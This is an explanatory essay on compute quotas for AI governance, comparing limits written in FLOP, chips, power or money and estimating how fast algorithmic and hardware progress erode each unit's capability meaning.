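# Choosing the unit of a compute quota, and how fast each unit loses its meaning

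## What a compute quota limits, and how its unit connects to capability

A compute quota limits the computing, or "compute", that a state or company may use to develop artificial intelligence. Developers train a modern AI model by using specialised chips to process large amounts of data and, over weeks or months, adjust the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, so several research groups have drafted international agreements that would cap compute. The European Union has taken a milder approach in law, using thresholds of training compute to trigger duties such as capability evaluations, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

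Whoever drafts a compute quota must choose whether to set it as a number of chips, an amount of arithmetic, an electrical load or a sum of money. Each unit is a proxy for the most capable AI system that a party can build within its limit. That link, the quota's capability meaning, changes over time as chips get faster and cheaper and researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. A fixed limit that keeps AI below some level of capability one year will allow AI above that level in a later year, and how soon that happens depends partly on the unit.

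### Why limit an input

People who propose compute quotas mostly care about capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the numbers in a treaty drafted by the institute's staff, and concedes that the ideal limit would apply to capabilities directly. But nobody can test what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one.

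*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why containment is so hard. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run it afterwards. The finished model is a file (about a terabyte for the top open models), and a government that has deleted every copy may be unable to prove it to a rival. Controlling use could therefore mean watching almost every small facility, whereas controlling training means watching a modest number of very large ones.

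Compute also has advantages over the other inputs. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, so accidental violations are less likely than under a capability limit, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. Chips are also harder to copy than algorithms and data, and very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that ASML alone makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls compute a good lever wherever regulation through inputs is warranted, but warns that progress in hardware and software will erode many such mechanisms over time.

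Two industry leaders have proposed targets other than compute. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety than cap compute, though he proposes no specific values. In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits partly in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). Perplexity avoids part of the timing problem because developers can measure it during training. But it is a transformation of cross-entropy loss, which MIRI considers meaningless until it is tied to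 real-world abilities, and making that connection is notoriously difficult.

Either idea could work for companies that let evaluators in. Rival states may never do so, and in that case the number of chips and the hours they ran are probably easier to check than the abilities of a secret model.

Compute is still only a rough proxy for capability. Better data and algorithms can make a model more capable than one trained with more compute, and researchers poorly understand how much capability comes from compute used after the main phase of training or while the model answers questions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends thresholds only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, and the Institute for Law & AI adds that any threshold needs a way to be updated. A quota depends more on the proxy than a filter does, because a developer whose harmless model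 is caught by a filter can continue after the examination, whereas a quota forbids the training run.

### The four units

The most direct unit is the **FLOP**, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind used in training. A quota in FLOP caps the total number of operations in a training run. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. For scale, Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

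A quota in **chips** counts machines. Because chips differ in speed, drafters usually convert them into H100-equivalents, multiples of the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, the chip generation on which AI developers spent the most in 2023 and 2024. The same draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. US export rules use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second, and the multiplication cancels that out, so a chip that runs 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed has the same TPP in both. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a planned American rule for data centres above 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. A quota can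 also measure chips by their speed alone, in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, enough for 5 H100s or 16 of the older A100s.

**Power** quotas would cap the electrical load, in megawatts, of the facilities that house the chips. They are appealing because outsiders can observe a large load, or at least its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A quota in **money** would cap spending on AI hardware or computing services, which can be traced through company accounts.

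Hardly anyone has proposed the last two. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight verification and treaty proposals. Four of them name a threshold, all in FLOP, FLOP/s or H100s.

Chips and installed power are stocks, meaning that a party has a certain amount at a given moment and may run it for as long as it likes. FLOP and yearly spending are flows, and a quota can cap FLOP per training run or per year. A limit on chips restrains everything a party does with them, including running finished models, while a limit on FLOP per run limits neither the number of runs nor the use of finished models. Leaving use unlimited matters more now that developers improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each question, which Barnett describes as a second axis of scaling beside training. Yearly spending also accumulates into a stock, since a party that spends its full allowance three years in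 a row owns three years' worth of chips, less whatever has worn out.

Limiting a stock and a flow together can achieve what neither limit achieves alone. MIRI calculates that sixteen hidden H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the draft treaty's prohibition begins. A run that long would be unprecedented, and somebody might notice it before it finished. Other pairs of limits work less well together. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, one of the eight proposals, prohibits runs above 10^27 FLOP and clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s. A cluster at that speed limit would take more than three years to reach the limit on runs, even at full utilization, so in practice the speed limit provides nearly all of the constraint. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has the same limit on runs but allows ten times the speed, which shortens the time to 116 days.

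Some recent proposals set quotas as shares of a company's compute instead of absolute amounts. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring American companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to outside customers (say, 70%) and to openly published safety work (say, 25%). The government would adjust those shares as it measured the capabilities of new models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) works out how companies could log such a split in chip-hours, weighted by chip type. A percentage alone doesn't cap the amount of compute a company uses, because a company that doubles its chips also doubles the amount of compute each percentage point represents. This is presumably why Lifland and colleagues also want capability measurements.

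### From money to effective compute

The four units are links in one chain. Money buys chips. Chips have a peak speed in FLOP/s. A real training run achieves only part of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and the part achieved is the run's utilisation. Speed, utilisation and time multiply to give the FLOP of the run:

*FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds*

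Power, like money, connects to capability through the number of chips. Dividing a facility's total power by the power each chip needs, including its share of cooling and networking, gives the number of chips the facility can run.

One more link leads towards capability. A given number of FLOP buys more today than it did some years ago, because algorithms, data and training methods have improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to observe this. One can hold capability fixed and watch the required training compute fall, or hold training compute fixed and watch capability rise. Both are views of algorithmic efficiency, and multiplying a run's FLOP by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base date gives its effective compute:

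*effective compute = FLOP × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base date*

If efficiency has tripled since the base date, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, because it should produce about the same model as 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have with the old methods. This idealisation assumes that an improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor in small and large runs, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test. Effective compute also excludes any gains from longer computation when the model is used.

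A quota fixes one link in the chain, and every later link can still improve. Under a quota in dollars, a party can buy more speed per dollar, raise utilisation, run for longer and adopt better algorithms without spending more. Under a quota in chips, it no longer benefits from lower prices but still benefits from faster chips. Counting in H100-equivalents instead fixes the next link, speed, but the party can still use its chips better or run them longer. It can also switch to a number format with fewer bits, which raises its operations per second without changing its TPP. Under a quota in FLOP, it can gain only from better algorithms, data and training methods.

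A quota late in the chain is also harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips directly but have to work forward from them to verify a limit on FLOP. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. The data centre's operator keeps a registry of what the chips have done, inspectors confirm that the registry is right, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

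### One cluster in all four units

A cluster of 100,000 H100s can serve as a single example for comparing the units. It is large but not extreme. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, fifteen times as much, according to *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated overview from the research organisation Epoch AI.

*Money.* Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000, so the chips cost $2.6 billion. That price excludes the server, the network and the building. Scher and colleagues give a price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, or about $31,000 each, which is about a fifth more.

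*Power.* The example assumes that each H100 draws its rated maximum of 700 watts, or 70 MW for all the chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure, which gives 175 MW for the facility. The multiplier is the least reliable number in the example, because Epoch AI derived it from a data centre with a newer Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72. Chips also do not always reach their rated power. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents would give only 100 MW.

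*Speed.* The example uses a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for one H100, close to the round 1,000 trillion implied by the 5,000-trillion cap above. The cluster's peak is then 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 1.6 billion TPP. This happens to be almost exactly Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, if he means 16-bit operations.

*Training compute.* Suppose the cluster trains one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at a utilisation of 40%. The result is

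*100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP*

Both the 100 days and the 40% are assumptions. The resulting compute is about 85 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and the cluster would pass Scher and colleagues' 10^24 limit after seven hours.

*Effective compute.* At the base date the gain in algorithmic efficiency is 1 by definition, so effective compute also starts at 3.4 × 10^26.

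A drafter who converts a FLOP limit into a number of chips can be off by a factor of 2.5, even without any technical progress, depending on the number format and utilisation assumed. MIRI's figure of 730 days for 16 H100s requires each chip to sustain about 10^15 operations per second, which is half the H100's 8-bit peak. Scher and colleagues do assume 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers in their cost estimates. On the more cautious assumption used here, 40% of the 16-bit peak, the same 16 chips would need five years.

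A quota in money has to specify whether it limits purchases, rentals or both. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, and Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on rental prices for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. At that rate, renting the compute for the example's run would cost about $340 million. Buying the cluster would cost $2.6 billion, but the owner could then use it for another run.

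### How fast an unchanged quota erodes

Suppose now that the parties agree on a number and leave it alone. Hold utilisation and the length of runs constant for the moment. Let *h* be the factor by which hardware improves each year, measured in whatever way matters for the unit in question, and let *a* be the yearly factor for algorithmic efficiency. After one year the same quota permits *h × a* times as much effective compute, after two years *(h × a)²* times, and after *t* years

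*effective compute permitted = starting value × (h × a)^t*

The yearly factor *h × a* is the quota's erosion rate. To find how long the permitted effective compute takes to double, set *(h × a)^t* equal to 2 and take logarithms:

*doubling time in years = ln 2 / (ln h + ln a)*

The value of *a* is the same for every unit. Only *h* depends on the drafters' choice.

| Quota written in | Value in the example | Stock or flow | What *h* measures |
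|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $2.6 billion of chips | Flow, if set per year | Growth in computing speed per dollar |
| Power | 175 MW | Stock | Growth in computing speed per watt |
| Chips, by number | 100,000 | Stock | Growth in speed per chip |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 100,000 | Stock | Nothing: *h* = 1 |
| Training compute | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP | Flow | Nothing: *h* = 1 |

Two provisional rates show how the formula behaves. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, which gives *a* = 3. For a quota in FLOP, *h* is 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63 years (about seven and a half months). For a quota in money, *h* is 1.49, Epoch AI's figure for the yearly growth in chip performance per dollar, and the doubling time drops to five and a half months. After three years, the FLOP quota permits 27 times as much effective compute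 as it did at the start, and the money quota 89 times as much. The parties to the FLOP quota would have to cut it from 3.4 × 10^26 to about 1.3 × 10^25 to restore the original limit on effective compute.

The gap between 27 and 89 is large, but the erosion that both quotas share is larger. The logarithms of the two factors add, and ln 3 is 1.10 while ln 1.49 is 0.40, so algorithms account for nearly three quarters of the erosion even for the money quota. Barnett quotes a range for *a* from 3 to 60 a year, and at 60 both quotas double in about two months. Choosing the best unit can bring *h* down to 1, but it does not change *a*.

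On present evidence, the quota itself does not slow *a* by much either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogued past algorithmic advances, estimated what fraction of them developers could have made under caps of various sizes, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues therefore also prohibits research that would advance AI capabilities. If that prohibition worked perfectly, *a* would fall to 1 and a quota in FLOP would keep its meaning indefinitely.

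The formula holds utilisation and run length constant, but quotas in chips, power and money all allow both to increase. These increases raise the starting value and then stop, whereas *h* and *a* compound. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a party that starts at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5, once. A full-year run on the example's cluster would yield about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 3.4 × 10^26, but few developers will want to wait several years for a model that better algorithms would have overtaken before it was finished.

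### Ceilings and shares

Whether erosion matters depends on what the quota is for. It may be meant as a capability ceiling, so that nobody builds a system beyond some level. MIRI's staff distinguish a strict version, in which no new model ever surpasses those that existed before the agreement, from their own aim of preventing superintelligence, which may allow models somewhat more capable than today's best. Erosion defeats both versions because the same quota allows a more capable system each year, until it allows the systems it was meant to prevent.

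Erosion also lets more developers reach a given level of capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which models the combined effect of cheaper hardware and better algorithms, distinguishes this access effect from a performance effect, by which each developer gets a better model for the same money. The access effect is at least as much of a problem for a ceiling. The 16 hidden H100s in the earlier example need 730 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a run started on them a year later reaches the same capability in about eight months. If this process continues until a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks control through compute would likely become infeasible.

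The other aim is to keep the ratio of compute between parties fixed, as naval treaties once did with tonnage. Suppose one state may have 100,000 H100s and another 50,000. If chips and algorithms improve equally for both, each state's effective compute grows by the same factor and the ratio stays at two to one. The parties don't need to know the factor. This kind of quota works in any unit, however fast the unit erodes, as long as it erodes at the same rate for both parties.

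The rate does change the head start that a given ratio gives the larger party. With a ratio of two to one, the smaller party reaches any level of effective compute one doubling time after the larger. At the provisional rate of *a* = 3, that is between seven and eight months, and faster erosion would make it shorter. A state that accepted the smaller share expecting to trail by a year or two would be much closer behind, and the larger party might feel that it had lost something even though the ratio had not changed.

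The cancellation requires both parties' algorithms to improve at the same rate. If one party's improve threefold a year and the other's only two and a half times, equal quotas in FLOP leave the first with 1.7 times the effective compute of the second after three years, and if the better methods are secret, outsiders can't tell. Hardware can differ even more. In the third quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.32 times the performance of a dollar spent on an H100, while a dollar spent on the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American export controls on China, bought 0.32 times. If two states had the same budget, but one could buy the GB300 and the other only the H20, their computing speeds would have differed sevenfold. Equal quotas in FLOP would have removed that difference, though not any difference in what their researchers knew.

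## How fast better algorithms and data cut the compute a capability needs

The provisional value of *a* = 3 comes from a study of language models released up to 2023. Other estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from a factor of about 1.6 to about 60. Under a quota in FLOP, the permitted effective compute would double in about a year and a half at the low figure and in two months at the high one. Some of this spread is noise from poor data. Much of the rest exists because researchers have measured different things under the same name, and not all of those things would continue at the same pace under a quota.

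### Two ways to measure the gain

Almost every estimate starts from a list of existing models and needs each model's release date, training compute and capability, usually judged by benchmarks (standard tests with known answers). Few models come with all three. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and researchers learn little from a benchmark once the best models answer nearly every question correctly.

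The more direct method holds capability fixed and tracks the training compute needed to reach it. A researcher picks a capability level, finds the first model that reached it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. On a logarithmic plot of compute against time, these models should fall roughly along a straight line, and its slope gives the yearly factor. If compute drops by a factor of ten per year, *a* is 10. The method assumes very little, but a handful of models often determine the whole line. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, a careless reading of that pair would imply a gain of 5^12 per year, or about 240 million.

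The other method fits one equation to many models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and then assumes that

*C = k × ln F + b*

Here *C* is a model's capability and *F* its training compute. The slope *k* describes how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with ln *F* smaller by Δ*b* / *k*, so

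*a = e^(Δb / k)*

*k* is hard to estimate because developers have increased their compute and improved their methods at the same time, and a fit across all models can't easily separate the two. The study therefore estimates *k* within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. It had enough data for three families, all from Meta's Llama series. Their average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so *a* = e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

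### Estimates from existing models

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the lead author, lists the result with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. The study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, an objection Ho calls potentially devastating. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

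Even if the figure is right, it covers only the period before developers put much effort into the later phases of training and before reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

The newer statistical estimate, sixfold a year from models released since 2023, is hardly more certain. It would be fourfold using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone, and the confidence intervals for the three model families together range from 1 to 50. Other defensible choices change it as much. Estimating *k* from all models gives 2.7, which is probably too low because it attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A plain regression of capability on compute and date gives 20. The line method, applied to the same data, gives a median of 10, with individual results from 2 to 400.

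The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by Aaron Scher that uses the line method throughout. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks, and drew a separate line for each of a dozen capability levels between 2023 and 2025. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. The mean, weighted by his confidence in each level, is about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, he expects a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

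Scher reran the analysis without Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 after an early objection that these two models drove the result. Both used a lot of compute for what they could do, so the next model to match either of them would look like a leap in efficiency. Without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's wider complaint, that the method is unreliable, is harder to dismiss. The slopes for single levels range from 2 to about 30,000 a year, which suggests that much of what the lines show is chance.

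There are also reasons to think the lines are too steep. One of Scher's checks compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed fell about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length, and uses so many more words per answer that it costs more to run. Part of its apparent gain in training efficiency therefore comes from shifting computing from training to use. Developers may also have trained newer models harder for the benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers publicise with ones they don't, and found only a small and statistically insignificant difference.

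Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated efficiency gains from what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of that fall came from competition and some from cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open models, which sell close to cost because anyone may host them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

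*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against reading that number as confirmation of the 2024 figure, or Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year as further confirmation. The first two numbers concern the cost of training a model. The third concerns the cost of using one, which the essay attributes mostly to developers getting better at copying the abilities of large models into small ones. Cheaper use doesn't count toward *a* for a limit on training runs, though it matters under the quotas that also limit use.

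Ho's own best guess, in the review for Epoch AI, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He gets there partly by including gains from the later phases of training, which the published estimates capture badly because there is little public data. Reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Ho also compares two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 and scores much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. He admits that his tenfold guess might change from one day to the next.

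| Source | Data | Yearly factor | Stated range | Doubling time of a FLOP quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 | 7.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models since 2023 | 6 | 1–50 | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, median line | Models of 2023–2025 | 16 | – | 3.0 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Models of 2023–2025 | about 60 | – | 2.0 months |
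| MIRI, expectation | Judgement | 20 | 2–200 | 2.8 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | Judgement, all training | 10 | 2–50 | 3.6 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of use, 2024–2025 | 3 | – | Does not apply |

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher says his lines measure the rate of catch-up, which is how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Progress at the frontier is a different quantity. It is how much better a model developers could build with a fixed amount of compute when nobody has yet built one that good.

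Developers catching up to the frontier have some advantages that the leader lacks. They know that the goal is attainable, and often roughly how the leader attained it. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of the leader's larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3% of its training compute. But distillation only transfers abilities that the larger model already has. Ho notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, but it doesn't give a developer greater abilities for the same 10^25 FLOP.

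A quota meant as a ceiling therefore depends mainly on the frontier rate. MIRI's stated aim is to prevent superintelligence, and developers can't distil a superintelligent model before one exists. The catch-up rate determines how long a developer working within the quota, or evading it, needs to reproduce the models that existed when the quota came into force.

For a low quota that is a long way to go. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 340 times below the 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP of the example run on 100,000 H100s. At Scher's expected rate of 20 a year, a developer at the limit would match that run in just under two years. At Ho's 10 it would take two and a half, and at the old rate of 3 more than five. Only then would the developer run out of better models to copy and have to continue at the frontier rate. (A treaty could lengthen the first stage by keeping the strongest models away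 from outsiders, as some companies already do with rivals.)

Scher's forecast for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp illustrates the early stage. The model, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly four times what the draft treaty allows. He predicted that a year later somebody would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the limit. The critic who distrusted his method predicted 3 × 10^23. Under either forecast, developers could match the model's score within a year without exceeding the treaty's limit.

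Measuring the frontier rate is harder because it requires knowing how good a model developers could have built in, say, 2017 if they had spent today's compute on the methods of the time, which nobody did. Instead, researchers usually train small models of several sizes with old and new methods, compare how performance improves with size under each, and extrapolate.

### Gains that grow with scale

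Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied the largest algorithmic change of the past decade, the move from LSTMs to Transformers. The LSTM, the standard language model before 2017, reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer relates all the words in a passage to each other directly. The researchers trained both kinds of model with between 1.6 million and 29 million adjustable numbers, tiny by present standards, and recorded each model's loss, its average error in predicting text.

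They found that the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Once they had subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, each design followed a power law. Write the remaining loss of the LSTM as *A × C^(−α)* and that of the Transformer as *B × C^(−β)*, where *C* is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with *C*, an LSTM then needs more compute by a factor of

*gain = constant × C^(β/α − 1)*

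With *β* larger than *α*, the gain grows with *C*. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency assume that the gain is the same at every scale, which would require the two exponents to be equal. At a level of loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a lower loss, which takes a Transformer around 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew nearly fourfold as its compute grew thirtyfold. An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26 instead of 7.9 and 29, and several commentaries still use those figures.

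Most other changes gave similar gains at every size. When the team undid four improvements that developers had adopted since 2017, such as a better way of marking the position of words, a modern Transformer became less efficient by a similar factor whatever its size. Most of the single changes they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, since multiplying the separate gains over the LSTM gives a total factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

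They identified one more change that pays off mainly at scale. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 rule, named after its first author, Kaplan, put too much of the compute into model size. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind corrected it with a model called Chinchilla and advised increasing both in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small runs, but the Kaplan rule wastes more compute as runs get larger.

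Gundlach and colleagues then extended all these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year since 2012. The first two, which depend on scale, contribute 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply.

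The 88% depends on an extrapolation that Ho calls heroic, because the LSTM runs ended below 10^17 FLOP and the curve has to hold for another five powers of ten. Over that range, a small error in either exponent becomes a very large error in the result. When the team varies the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, the two changes still account for most of the gain, but the exact multipliers change. Some of the weakness of large LSTMs may also be due to a lack of tuning, since hardly anyone has tried to tune them. The project's estimate of the Transformer's advantage at 2017 scale, a factor of 77, is supported by the similar factor of 60 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from published models. But its total is still 6.5 times smaller than their 22,000, which could reflect better data, a wrong exponent or many small innovations that nobody tested.

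### What happens to the rate under a cap

Between 2012 and 2023, the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold every year. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute, so it also grew every year, even without new algorithms. A statistical fit that attributes all progress beyond raw compute to the passage of time treats this growth as new algorithms. A cap on training compute would stop this part of the gain from growing, so an erosion rate calculated from past data would be too high.

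Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of efficiency improvement can depend on the baseline. They take a series of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of this series grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers. For a quota, the sensible baseline is the set of methods in use on the day the quota takes effect, because the starting value already includes everything those methods can achieve at the permitted scale.

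Using the older version of the paper, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months, but would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought appears to spread the gains over 2017 to 2025. Hans Gundlach, the paper's first author, spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives a factor of 1.58 a year and a doubling time of about 18 months. Most of that 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which developers can make only once.

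The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest among programmers, provides a check that doesn't rely on LSTMs. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as they can, using a fixed collection of text and eight H100s. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), compared the records with the contest's baseline, Andrej Karpathy's 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2 model, trained on newer text. The number of operations needed fell about thirtyfold. Gundlach treats this as a proxy for progress since the original GPT-2 of 2019 and spreads it over seven years, which gives a factor of 1.6 a year. Nearly all the time saved in the contest came from doing fewer operations, not from running the chips more efficiently. Some of the tricks would probably fail in larger models, so if anything the contest overstates the rate of progress in methods that also work in larger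 models.

However, scale dependence does not account for the high catch-up figures. Scher's lines track the compute needed for a fixed capability, which would stay constant if methods did not change. Whatever inflates those lines must be something else, such as distillation, training aimed at the benchmarks, or longer reasoning. Ho adds that models have improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain through scale.

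Future progress is less clear than past progress, and Forethought gives an argument in each direction. If most past gains needed rising compute, a cap should slow progress. But if each scale has its own stock of methods that work only there, we can infer little from past experience at small scale about how large the stock is at the scale of the cap. Estimates for the mixture-of-experts design are a reason for caution because they differ widely. The paper treats its gain as a constant factor of 2, while one other study puts it at 7 for runs of 10^22 FLOP and another at 20 for runs of 10^20 FLOP, and both find that the gain increases with compute.

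Some plans for quotas that rise over time would let training runs grow while holding back algorithmic progress. Forethought thinks this would be very difficult, since each increase in scale makes better methods easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a clumsy version would beat an LSTM a hundredfold at today's scale, and somebody would soon stumble on it. A fixed cap avoids this problem. Forethought concludes that such a cap would work better than its designers assume, which weakens the case for restricting research alongside it.

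### Better data

Better algorithms alone do not explain the faster estimates well. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times more efficient. But as Ho says, the two designs are not that different. Much of the improvement may have come from better training text.

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes the case most fully. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter the pages heavily, mix them in tested proportions and add synthetic data (text written by other models) aimed at the tasks the model should do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a supplier of training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars by August 2025. Beren thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more again, through new model architectures and reinforcement learning,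 in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. But he thinks reinforcement learning itself began to work largely because better data had made models good enough to succeed some of the time.

The newest experiment supports him, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe by 3.7. Because these gains overlap, the newest data and recipe together reduced it by a factor of only about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, rather than the 44 that multiplying the two gains would give.

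That figure is very close to the 1.58 and 1.6 above, but partly by coincidence, because Patel and Han count better data and the speedrun excludes it. When Gundlach adds a rough allowance for the original GPT-2's poorer data and poorer use of it, the thirtyfold gain becomes about 300-fold, or a factor of 2.2 a year. He attributes only a factor of two to four over the period to better text quality. GPT-2's developers trained on a small collection of text many times over, and a larger one of the same quality would have greatly reduced the compute they needed.

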